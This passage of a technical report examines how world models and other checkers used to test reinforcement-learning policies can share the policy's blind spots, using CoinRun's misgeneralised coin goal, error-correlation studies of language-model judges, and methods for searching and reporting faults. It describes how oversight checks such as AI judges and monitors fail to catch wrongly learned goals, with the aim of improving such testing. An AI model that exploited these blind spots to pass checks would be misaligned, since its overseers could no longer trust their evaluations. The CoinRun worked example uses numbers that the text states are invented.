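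If the policy and the world model can both use the separating data, training both on it should improve both, but any flaw in the data will then affect both. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, analyse this kind of trade-off for separately written programs. Their examples of a shared influence include a correction to the specification and a set of test cases used on both programs. Such an influence can make each program more reliable while also making it more likely that when one fails, the other does too.

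They extend the formula of Littlewood and Miller to allow for an influence E that may turn out well or badly:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov_E(θ_A, θ_B | X)].

Only the last term is new. For each input X, it measures whether the influence makes that input harder or easier for both programs together, then averages over inputs. In the earlier formula, the recordings were fixed. Here E is the batch of separating data that a developer is about to collect, so its quality is not yet known.

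To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a policy has a hidden fault with probability 0.5, and a world model trained on the same recordings misses that fault with probability 0.95. A developer makes a batch of levels with moved coins, and the batch has a 90% chance of being sound. If it is sound, training the policy on it reduces the probability of the fault to 0.02, and training the world model on it reduces the probability of a miss to 0.1. If the batch instead has an unnoticed flaw, such as a crate under every moved coin, training on it reduces neither probability.

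| Who trains on the batch | Policy has the fault | Check misses it when present | Fault survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| World model only | 50% | 18.5% | 9.3% |
| Policy only | 6.8% | 95% | 6.5% |
| Both, on the same batch | 6.8% | 72.5% | 4.9% |
| Both, on separately made batches | 6.8% | 18.5% | 1.3% |

Training both the policy and the world model on the same batch is better than giving the batch to only one of them, but it makes the check much weaker than its average performance suggests. When the policy has the fault after training, it is usually because the batch was flawed, and that flaw has also ruined the world model. With separately made batches, the fault survives about a quarter as often as with a shared one.

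Salako and Strigini prove a general version of this result. If two programs come from statistically identical processes, replacing a shared influence with two independent ones of the same quality never increases the expected rate of joint failure. For different processes, such as those that produce a policy and a world model, the result holds as long as the influence doesn't tend to help one where it harms the other. Training the two models on separate, sound data usually meets this condition, although the RoboCasa results suggest that failure data may not.

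Salako and Strigini add that removing a shared influence altogether can make matters worse. Dropping a round of tests that both programs would have undergone makes the programs less dependent on each other but also less reliable. Similarly, keeping the separating data from the policy just to keep it different from the world model would nearly double the chance that the fault survives in this example, from 4.9% to 9.3%. They mention that the Boeing 777's developers decided against separately written application software because strict isolation would have hindered communication. They regard such all-or-nothing choices as mistaken, since partial separation may be better than either extreme.

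The second batch of data needs a different designer or level generator, because two halves of a single batch would have the same flaw. Both batches must be large enough to be effective.

Some separating data should stay out of both training sets so that the tester can use it to measure the miss probability. Xu and colleagues' repaired model scored 17% of the failures in its training data as successes, compared with 30% of new failures, so a test on the training failures would have understated the miss probability by 13 percentage points.

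The best use of a second batch of data depends on its form. If it consists of playable levels, the tester can run the policy in them directly and doesn't need a world model for that pair of features. The tester can't run the policy in recordings, because they don't respond to its actions, but training the world model on them lets the tester find out how the policy would behave in the recorded scenes.

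## Using a different architecture, objective or kind of checker

Developers who cannot get separating data can still make the world model differ from the policy by training it from a new random seed, giving it a different architecture (the layout of the network) or changing its training objective. These changes can lower q, the chance that the world model learns the same wrong feature as the policy, but they add no information about whether the coin or the wall earns the reward. A checker that gets its knowledge from elsewhere, such as a reward rule written by a programmer, can supply that information.

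### Several world models from different seeds

Changing the seed requires one more training run, and how much it helps depends on which features the agent must choose between. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then made each choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When it was green, many chose the line and others the gem. A second agent would therefore usually have repeated the first one's choice in the red test, but often not in the green one. The seed also determined which mazes each agent trained on, so the starting weights may not explain all of the variation.

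Some alternative solutions are very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If a world model that avoids the policy's mistake is equally rare, training five copies has about a 1% chance of producing one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple learning problem in which stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, reliably favours a spurious shortcut.

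Developers can also train an ensemble, meaning several world models with different seeds, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Let f₁, …, f_K be their predictions of a quantity whose true value is y, and let f̄ be the average prediction. Then

(1/K) Σ (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (f_k − f̄)².

The left side is the average squared error, which the tester wants to know. Without knowing y, the tester can measure only the last term, the spread of the predictions. Suppose five reward heads score a character standing at a bare wall, where the true reward is 0. If three predict 10 and two predict 0, the spread is 24, which is a clear warning. If all five predict 10, the spread is 0 even though the average squared error is 100.

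If each copy independently learns to reward the wall with probability q, all five do so with probability q⁵. That is 3% when q is 0.5 and 77% when q is 0.95, so an ensemble helps least with the pairs that cause the most trouble. Copies can also all give the same partly wrong answer. Ridge regression has only one solution for a given dataset, so all reward heads trained that way would give the bare wall the undeserved 0.33 from the earlier example.

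The spread is still useful where recordings are few or noisy, because the copies tend to fill the gaps differently and the tester learns to distrust that part of the rollout. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why the spread fails to reveal spurious correlations, with a toy problem in which one feature determines the label and another usually accompanies it. A model that has learned the accompanying feature is confidently wrong when the two don't occur together. If its uncertainty determines which examples people label next, they label ones that it already classifies correctly, and it learns little. A tester who inspects only the rollouts on which an ensemble disagrees could overlook the bare wall in the same way.

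If copies of a world model trained on the same recordings disagree about a rollout, that is a good reason to distrust it, but their agreement is weak evidence that the rollout is right. Literature searches found no study that measures how often ensembles of world models agree on a prediction that hides a policy's wrong goal.

### Changing the architecture

Image classifiers allow cleaner comparisons of architecture and data than robots do, because researchers can cheaply retrain them on a fixed set of photographs. One common measure of shared errors is error consistency,

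κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images that two classifiers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent classifiers that are each 90% accurate match in this sense on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared the effects of changing the architecture and changing the training data. A ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs shared more errors than two copies of ResNet-50 did when one was trained on those photographs and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the photographs so that an object's texture no longer indicates what it is, which makes it separating data for shape and texture. The paper's proposed explanation is that any sufficiently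 flexible network will pick up the same shortcuts from the same data.

Restricting what a network can use changed its errors more than replacing it with another flexible network. A vision transformer's errors were more like those of ResNet-50 than those of BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image. This suggests making a reward head different by restricting its input. If the coin and the wall are on the tester's list, the developers can black out the wall in the reward head's input during training and testing. Unless something else in the image reveals the wall's position, the reward head then has to rely on another sign of reward, most obviously the coin. This method needs no new recordings for the reward head, but it works only for pairs that someone has thought of.

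Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an ordinary change of architecture reduces shared errors. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that networks with different architectures had about the same error consistency as networks that differed only because of random variation in the graphics hardware. The paper attributes much of the overlap to the images, many of which nearly all networks get right or nearly all get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term describes the same effect in software.

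Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found a larger benefit. They compared 82 image classifiers, mostly limiting the analysis to those with 74% to 78% accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. Errors overlapped most between networks that differed only in their seed, and progressively less between those that differed in training settings, architecture, objective and data, in that order. But only two models were in the objective category, and the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both objective and data. The ordering is therefore stronger evidence for changing the data than for changing the objective.

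The same study supports using a weaker checker if it is different enough. CLIP, which had learned from different data with a different objective, was only 63.3% accurate, but combining it with a 76.2% accurate network raised accuracy to 77.7%. CLIP did better on pictures of human-made things, and the other network did better on pictures of nature.

### What language models share

Studies of language models can compare many more models, but with less control over what differs between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and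 13%.

The 60% isn't a miss probability. Suppose one model judges another by comparing answers. It misses a mistake only if it is wrong on the same question and also gives the same wrong answer, so

P(miss | mistake) = P(judge wrong | mistake) × P(same answer | both wrong).

A judge misses another model's mistake when it gives the same wrong answer. If the judge is wrong on 40% of the questions that the other model gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it misses 24% of the mistakes. If the two chose their wrong answers at random, it would miss 13%. The 60% measures only how often the wrong answers match. How often the judge is also wrong matters just as much, because the share of mistakes it misses is the product of the two rates.

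On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Models with the same base architecture may also be fine-tuned from the same original model, so the 8 points may not be due to the architecture. More accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors. Errors in the answer key would produce some of this agreement, because two accurate models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

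*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. It compared 130 models using a version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Harder questions did not explain the trend. The paper also found that models acting as judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

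Goel and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba with transformers, the usual design for language models, to see whether architecture matters. Mamba processes text by updating a running summary instead of comparing each word with earlier ones. The table gives their similarity scores, where 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

| Pair of models | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
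|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that an alternative architecture may not be enough to make models diverse. The most similar pair of base models has two different architectures but the same developer, which fits that conclusion. But Falcon Mamba's similarity to Llama and Mistral is less than half of Falcon Transformer's in all four comparisons in their table, which suggests that changing the architecture helps more than they conclude. The results include only one Mamba family and don't control for training data, so they don't firmly support either interpretation.

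Code provides a more practical test, because researchers can measure how much redundancy actually improves reliability. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then took majority votes among groups of three or five. They defined

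effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program).

A score of 1 would mean that voting improved reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently. The overall scores were 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. By these figures, it would have risen to about 0.95 if the failures had been independent.

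| What the programs share or vary | Three programs: same | Three programs: varied | Five programs: same | Five programs: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for more programs is thus the least effective option, much like retraining a world model with a new seed. Carefully choosing which models to pair helped more than adding programs. The pair with the least correlated failures reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

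Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on the overall dimensions of a grid instead of how its contents were arranged. Two world models can likewise produce different rollouts because of a shared fault, so different symptoms are not evidence of independent causes. In this study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, the reverse of the trend on the multiple-choice leaderboards. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which result would apply to a world model.

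Some high error correlations partly reflect how researchers calculate them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so every model's error includes the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters chose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. The 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models share a bias.

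### Separating architecture from data

Different companies' language models learn from much of the same public text, so it is unclear from these studies whether shared data or similar architectures cause the shared errors. Spiro makes this point about the forecasting results. Separating the two causes requires training different architectures on identical data.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama transformer with a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters. They examined how well loss on general text predicts loss on tests such as science questions, using more than 6,000 saved versions of these and other models. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing from Llama to Mamba barely affected it. But loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss while failing on different questions.

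*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) matched training even more closely. It trained three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. The models went through consistent behavioral phases, but this was also true across different training data, so the finding does not show that shared data made the models alike.

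*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It found that architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which of two internal mechanisms a model learned for keeping track of a changing situation. GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the mechanisms, whereas Pythia models tended towards one when they started from pretrained weights and the other when they did not. When several solutions fit the data, the one learned may depend on the network, as with the coin and the wall.

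*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) measured shared errors directly, with smaller models. On a dataset of California house prices, models as different as linear regression and neural networks had positively correlated errors. Some of that correlation probably comes from houses whose prices are hard to predict from the recorded features, whatever the method. No study of large language models seems to have varied data and architecture separately and then counted shared errors on individual questions.

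The language-model results apply only loosely to world models, because language models answering the same question share a task, while a policy chooses actions and a world model predicts their consequences. The results apply more directly when a vision-language model grades the rollouts of a policy built on a related model, since both may misread the same scene. For a world model trained from scratch, they mainly show that a different developer or architecture does not guarantee independent errors. None of the results gives a value for the miss probability.

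### Changing the objective

A policy and a world model already have different objectives. Changing the reward head's objective as well would not determine whether it associates reward with the coin or the wall, since both fit the recorded rewards equally well. A new objective may favour one of them, as Suau's results suggest, but it can't be relied on to favour the right one.

Some methods train several predictors to fit the same data in different ways. One example is Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023). According to the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, it trains one network with several output heads and penalises mutual information between their predictions on extra, unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another. *Agree to Disagree* follows a similar principle.

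Suppose two heads each classify CoinRun images as "reward" or "no reward". In half of the unlabelled images the character is touching both the coin and the wall beside it, and in the other half it is touching neither. Any two heads that fit the recordings then give identical answers on these images, so their mutual information is 1 bit whether both have learned the coin or one has learned the coin and the other the wall. The penalty therefore cannot favour the more diverse pair.

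Adding unlabelled images with moved coins, until the four combinations of touching or not touching the coin and the wall are equally common, lowers the mutual information between a coin head and a wall head to 0. Two coin heads still have 1 bit, so the penalty favours one head of each kind. The method reduces the need for data but doesn't remove it, because some images must still show one feature without the other.

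The company Aligned AI applied this approach to the game with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After ordinary training, its agent moved mainly to the right through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE then produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function instead of a real reward.

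*CoinRun* reports that the resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary policy and 55.5% for one that kept moving right. An agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. The company was testing its own product, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm produces its two functions.

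A tester could score every rollout with two such functions, without choosing between them in advance, and a person would review the rollouts on which they differed. When the misguided policy ran past the coin, the wall function would score that as a success and the coin function would score it as a failure. The unlabelled images could come from an image editor, or perhaps from recordings of other games. Two functions may not be enough if three or more features always occur together in the data, and the method does not correct a dynamics model that moves the coin back to the wall. Literature searches found no later work that tests forced disagreement on a world model.

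### Rules and simulators written by hand

If a programmer writes the reward rule from Langosco and colleagues' experiment into the checker, the checker doesn't have to infer the goal from recordings. With every other change discussed so far, either training or a person who reviews disagreements determines whether the goal is the coin or the wall.

Applying the rule to an imagined rollout is harder than in the game. The game's code stores the positions of the character and the coin, but a rollout contains only generated images, so the checker needs a detector to find them. If the developers train the detector on ordinary CoinRun images, it may learn to predict a coin beside every end wall, which would bring back the correlation. They could instead train it on images of coins in other places. Even a perfect detector and rule would correct only the reward head's error. If the world model had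 corrupted the scene, they would still be scoring a false video.

A hand-written simulator replaces the dynamics model as well. The CoinRun program handles a moved coin correctly because its rule for collecting a coin doesn't depend on the wall. But its level generator put every training coin at the end. So even if a simulator's rules are independent of the recordings, its usual scenes may not be, and the tester still has to change them.

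Hand-written checkers have blind spots too. A programmer may simplify how cloth folds or how a wet cup slips, and the simulator will then miss faults that depend on those details. These errors don't come from the recordings, so there is less reason to expect them to match the policy's. That advantage disappears if the policy trained in the same simulator, because it may have learned to exploit the same simplifications. A reward rule can catch a policy that learned the wrong goal from a correct rule, but if the rule itself is wrong, both the policy and the checker will follow it.

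Literature searches found no study that compares how often hand-written simulators and learned world models miss the same policy's faults. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark cannot provide this comparison because it treats a conventional simulator's results as correct. If such a simulator exists and is accurate enough for the fault in question, the tester can edit its scenes and run the policy there directly. Simulators are difficult to write for cloth, liquids and crowded kitchens, so a hand-written success rule combined with a world model trained on data other than the policy's is probably more practical in those cases.

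## Searching beyond the training scenes and reading a search that finds nothing

Once a tester has a world model and an independent way to score its rollouts, the search can work through the list of inseparable features. For each pair, the steps are:

1. Write down what the policy will do if it has learned the intended feature, and what it will do if it has learned the other one.
2. Build a starting scene in which those two behaviours differ.
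3. Check that the scene survives in the world model, using fixed lists of actions instead of the policy. Drop the scene if it doesn't.
4. Run the policy from the scene several times with fresh random seeds.
5. Judge the rollouts against step 1, using a person, a hand-written rule or a separate vision-language model. The reward head may have made the same mistake as the policy.
6. Stage a sample of the scenes in the real environment, including some where the rollouts looked fine.

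Testers check the scene before running the policy because, once they have watched the policy fail, they may be tempted to blame the world model. The real-world sample needs successes as well as failures, because staging only the failures would show how many were false alarms but not how many faults the search missed. The sample also guards against false videos, which even a good judge can't correct.

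### Altering one feature at a time

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, tried an early version of this procedure in two small simulated tasks, without a learned world model. In one, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the policy learned to rely on the description. Their algorithm selected situations where the policy's estimate of future reward peaked, then forced one feature at a time to a new value and ran the policy for three more steps.

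The algorithm found 16 such situations and tried about nine altered versions of each. It flagged four, one for each possible destination, and in all of them the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. In the other task, a policy that had learned to copy the car in front drove through a red light when that car did.

A policy can also fail in an altered scene because the task is impossible there. To rule this out, Gajcin and Dusparic trained other policies on different subsets of the features, and counted a failure as a fault in the policy only if one of the others did much better in the same scene. With an image-based world model, a tester could instead show that some fixed sequence of actions succeeds.

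The algorithm alters every feature in turn, so nobody has to guess which two features the policy has confused. But it needs a list of named features that a simulator can set, and images don't come with such a list. Gajcin and Dusparic also planted both faults themselves and chose by hand which subsets of features to compare.

### Editing, steering and curricula

The most direct way to reach a new scene with images is to edit the first frame. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the DeepMind group used an image editor with text instructions to change the overhead camera's view. A version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras. The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the group's best policy, Veo predicted that the toys would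 matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Tests on the real robot gave the same order, and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

A tester can run a sweep like this without naming a pair first. If success falls whenever the cloth is red, the tester learns that the policy depends on the background, even if they never suspected it. A CoinRun tester who had never thought about the coin's position could find the fault by moving each visible object in turn. The sweep would still miss faults that involve something nobody thought to vary, and faults that appear only when two things change together.

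Another approach keeps the starting scene and searches for unlucky outcomes. In video world models that work by removing random noise, different noise gives a different future for the same actions. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, adjust the noise until the video shows a failure that someone has described in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model watches the video and answers yes or no, and the method changes the noise to increase

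log p(yes) − log p(no).

A second term penalises noise that doesn't resemble an ordinary random sample, because the world model tends to produce implausible videos from such noise.

Seo and colleagues tested this on 100 recorded robot runs that had ended in failure, in tasks such as stacking blocks and moving an open bag of coffee. Given the starting images and the recorded actions, the world model showed a failure in 54% of cases without steering and 94% with it. This is a large improvement, but they had fine-tuned the world model on 100 to 250 runs of each task, including failures.

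In their driving experiments, a world model that had never trained on collisions could not produce one even when steered towards it. In one example, the other car disappeared instead. Steering can find failures to which the world model assigns a low probability, but not failures it cannot generate. If the policy and the world model share a blind spot because neither was trained on a certain outcome, steering won't remove it.

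Steering is also a poor fit for wrongly learned goals, because it changes chance events and these failures don't depend on chance. In an ordinary level, the CoinRun policy runs to the end and collects the coin, so steering could only produce accidents such as falling into a hazard. The tester would first have to move the coin. Steering is slow too. On the driving model, 20 rounds of adjustment took about half an hour on a high-end processor, compared with a minute or two for an ordinary video. Seo and colleagues scored fixed sequences of actions, so it is unclear how well the method works when a policy reacts to the steered images.

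An algorithm can also choose the scenes. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) did this to train policies, not to check them, in five games, including CoinRun. They trained a world model on a million steps from 200 levels, played by expert, half-trained and random players. The policy then trained only on rollouts generated by the world model. About half of these restarted from images that had scored well earlier, with the score measuring how much the results exceeded what the policy's critic had predicted. In new CoinRun levels, the resulting policy averaged 6.20 points out of 10, compared with 5.31 for the best of six methods that used no world model.

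Nobody has to think of a pair here either, but every imagined rollout starts from a recorded image. If the coin is at the end of every recorded level, the curriculum can only choose among levels of that kind. The score would also have to change before the method could search for faults. A policy that reaches a bare wall and gets no reward does worse than its critic predicted, and the formula counts such shortfalls as zero. Counting them would direct the search towards the fault, provided that the reward predictor gave no reward at the wall. It might give one, because Güzel and colleagues trained it on the same recordings as the world model.

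| Method | What a person must supply | What the method cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one feature at a time | A list of features, and a simulator that can set them | Features missing from the list |
| Editing the first frame | A pair to separate, or general kinds of change to try | Changes nobody thought of, and scenes that the world model corrupts |
| Steering the noise | A description of the failure | Failures that need a different starting scene, or that the world model cannot generate |
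| Curriculum over recorded scenes | A score for choosing scenes | Starting scenes that aren't in the recordings |

### Getting the coin by accident

A search that reaches the right scene can still miss the problem if the tester measures the wrong thing. For example, the number of coins a policy collects is a poor guide to whether it seeks them. The standard agent in *CoinRun*, trained with the coin always at the end, got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, but a baseline that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%.

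With 50,000 test levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than 11 standard errors, so it isn't due to chance in which levels were sampled. But it doesn't show that the agent seeks coins. An agent that is better at avoiding monsters and lava will survive to pass more coins, which is the paper's preferred explanation. Individual levels were more revealing. In the one where the standard agent kept jumping at the end wall, the agent that Aligned AI had retrained to pursue the coin turned back and collected it. In another level, with monsters near the coin, the standard agent stayed away from the monsters and got stuck, while the retrained agent jumped straight to the coin.

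A better baseline is the same policy with the coin removed. For a spot c in the level, let

e = P(policy reaches c | coin at c) − P(policy reaches c | no coin).

If the policy ignores coins, the two probabilities are equal and e is 0, even if the policy collects 59% of them. Skill at avoiding hazards affects both probabilities, so it largely cancels out. Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison when they hid the coin from their policy.

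The test works best when c is off the usual path. In 20 levels with randomly placed coins, the standard agent would get about 12 coins and the retrained agent, which succeeded in 71.70% of levels, about 14. That difference is too small to tell the two agents apart. If the coin were instead on a ledge that an agent running right reaches only 5% of the time, an agent that ignored coins would get about one coin in 20 levels, while one that sought them might still get 14.

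A policy could also head for the coin and die on the way, which e would miss. The tester can therefore check whether the path changes when the coin moves. Let τ(c₁) and τ(c₂) be the policy's paths with the coin in two different places, let τ′(c₁) be a repeat run with the coin in the first place, and let d be the average distance between two paths. Then

Δ = E[d(τ(c₁), τ(c₂))] − E[d(τ(c₁), τ′(c₁))].

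The second term removes the variation that occurs even when nothing changes. The comparison should stop before the character could touch either coin, because touching one ends the level. If the policy ignores coins, Δ is 0. A positive Δ shows that the coin's position affects the policy, but the policy might be avoiding coins rather than seeking them. To tell which, the tester needs to check whether the path bends toward the coin or away from it.

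### A CoinRun search from start to finish

I found no published search of this kind in CoinRun, so the numbers in this example are invented. Running one would take little compute, since Güzel and colleagues trained their world model and reward predictor for each game in about ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

Suppose the tester trains a similar world model on the policy's own training recordings, to test whether the policy seeks the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Güzel and colleagues' variable-length rollouts lasted between 5 and 22 steps, which is too short for a whole level, so the tester starts each rollout close to the coin. The tester finds 30 recorded moments when the character is about to run under a ledge and paints a coin on the ledge. The coin has to appear in four consecutive frames, because the world model predicts each frame from the previous four. The unedited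 frames serve as the comparison without a coin. A policy that seeks coins should jump onto the ledge, and one that runs right should stay below.

Before running the policy, the tester tries two fixed lists of actions. The first makes the character stand still for 20 steps, and the coin stays in place in 21 of the 30 scenes. The second makes the character jump onto the ledge, and in 17 of those 21 scenes the rollout shows it collecting the coin. The other 13 scenes are unusable. If the coin fades before the character gets near it, even a coin-seeking policy will run past the spot where it was.

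The tester runs the policy ten times in each of the 17 scenes, with and without the coin, and a person counts how often the character reaches the ledge. It does so in 9 of 170 rollouts with the coin and 8 of 170 without, so e is about 0.006. The tester then builds ten of the original 30 scenes in the real game, including four that the world model had corrupted, and runs the policy ten times in each version. The written finding might read:

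When the coin is on a ledge above the usual path, the policy runs past it, probably because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. In the world model, the policy reached the ledge in 9 of 170 rollouts with a coin there and 8 of 170 without one. A person judged every rollout. In the real game, the policy reached the ledge in 4 of 100 runs with a coin and 5 of 100 without. Moving the coin one tile to either side made no difference. These tests do not show whether the policy is seeking the end wall or simply moving right. The world model, which learned from the policy's own training recordings, lost the coin in 13 of 30 scenes.

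The finding describes the behaviour separately from its likely cause. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction about their benchmark, whose labels describe what a policy visibly did but don't establish why. The developers could test the cause by retraining the policy with the coin in varied positions and repeating the search.

### When the world model invents a failure

Some failures in imagined rollouts would never happen in reality. The DeepMind group's world model underestimated success in both edited and ordinary scenes. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The group had particular trouble simulating contact with small objects.

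False alarms can easily outnumber real faults. Suppose 5% of the pairs on a list correspond to a real fault, and the search flags 80% of the real faults and 20% of the sound pairs. Only 17% of its alarms are real (0.04/0.23). Staging the flagged scenes would still be less work than staging the whole list, but the developers shouldn't retrain a policy because of an unconfirmed rollout.

Steering towards failure makes this problem worse unless something keeps the videos plausible. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random 20% of the time, so they could work out which sequences of actions might really lead it into a forbidden area. Their full method found most of the dangerous sequences and raised few false alarms. Without its penalty on unusual noise, it wrongly flagged many safe ones.

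On the real robot tasks, the full method also flagged some runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, because a risky action sometimes works. They gave flagged demonstrations a tenth of the usual weight when fine-tuning a policy, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%, which suggests that many flags were informative. Repeating the flagged actions on the robot would be a more direct test. But a failure that depends on bad luck is weak evidence that a policy learned the wrong goal, since even a policy that seeks coins will occasionally miss a jump.

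A search that keeps the worst of many noisy results will exaggerate how bad they are. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Where World Models Break* by settling the list of bad cases first, then rerunning them with new random seeds and trying slightly different starting scenes. They were searching for scenes that a world model predicts badly, but the same precaution applies to a search for faults in a policy. When the task was to push a block to a target, prediction error averaged 1.252 on their scale near the worst scenes and 0.546 near randomly chosen ones, so the worst results were not isolated accidents.

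Discarding every strange rollout would avoid some false alarms, but it would also remove the unfamiliar situations that the search is meant to reach. Automatic hallucination signals are therefore better used to decide which scenes to stage.

### Reporting that a search found nothing

If a search finds no faults, the policy may be sound, the search may never have reached a scene where the policy fails, or the world model may not have reproduced the failure. Readers can tell these apart only if the tester reports what they did.

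The report should list every pair, including those the tester couldn't test, and give the number of scenes built for each and the number that survived in the world model. If the coin disappeared from all 30 edited scenes, the search provides no evidence about coins, however many rollouts the tester ran.

A report of an empty search should also state how the tester chose the scenes and how many they tried. Shi and colleagues searched 12,016 possible starting arrangements of the block-pushing task for ones with a prediction error above a set threshold. Random searches with 64 tries found one only 10.9% of the time, so most found nothing even though such arrangements existed. Their own search method succeeded 54.7% of the time. They recommend that a record of a failure include the scene that triggers it, the size of the search, the measure used, the result on new seeds and what happens in similar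 scenes. All of these except the trigger have an equivalent in an empty search.

The miss rate on known failures needs the most explanation. *Rollback* (2026), which describes a way to improve robot policies with imagined rollouts, replayed the actions of eight failed real runs five times each in its world model. The reward model scored none of the 40 rollouts as a success, so the measured miss rate was zero. But all eight failures came from the same task. Even if they had been eight unrelated kinds of failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). The world model had also trained on recordings of those same runs, so the result is weak evidence about failures it hasn't seen. A report should therefore give the number of unrelated kinds of failure and whether any were in the world model's training data.

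Zhang and colleagues point out that their results describe complete systems, including the rollout schedule and the software that connects the policy to the world model. A miss rate measured with one set-up may not hold if either changes, so the report should also describe the set-up.

Finally, the report should state what data the policy and the world model share, including any pretraining data, and whether the judge shares it too. This information is needed even when the miss rate on known failures is low, because those failures may not include a wrongly learned goal.

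Suppose a list has 12 pairs, each with a 10% chance of a fault, and only seven are left with usable scenes. The search tests those seven with a miss rate of 30% and finds nothing. By the update rule given earlier, the expected number of faults across all 12 pairs falls from 1.2 to about 0.73. The five untested pairs account for 0.5 of that, and more rollouts for the other seven would not reduce that 0.5. The report should therefore mark the five pairs "not tested" instead of "no fault found".

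Developers can also keep looking for problems after deployment. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between a world model's predictions and what the agent then observes to detect changes in the environment. Developers could add scenes where this gap is large to their next search.
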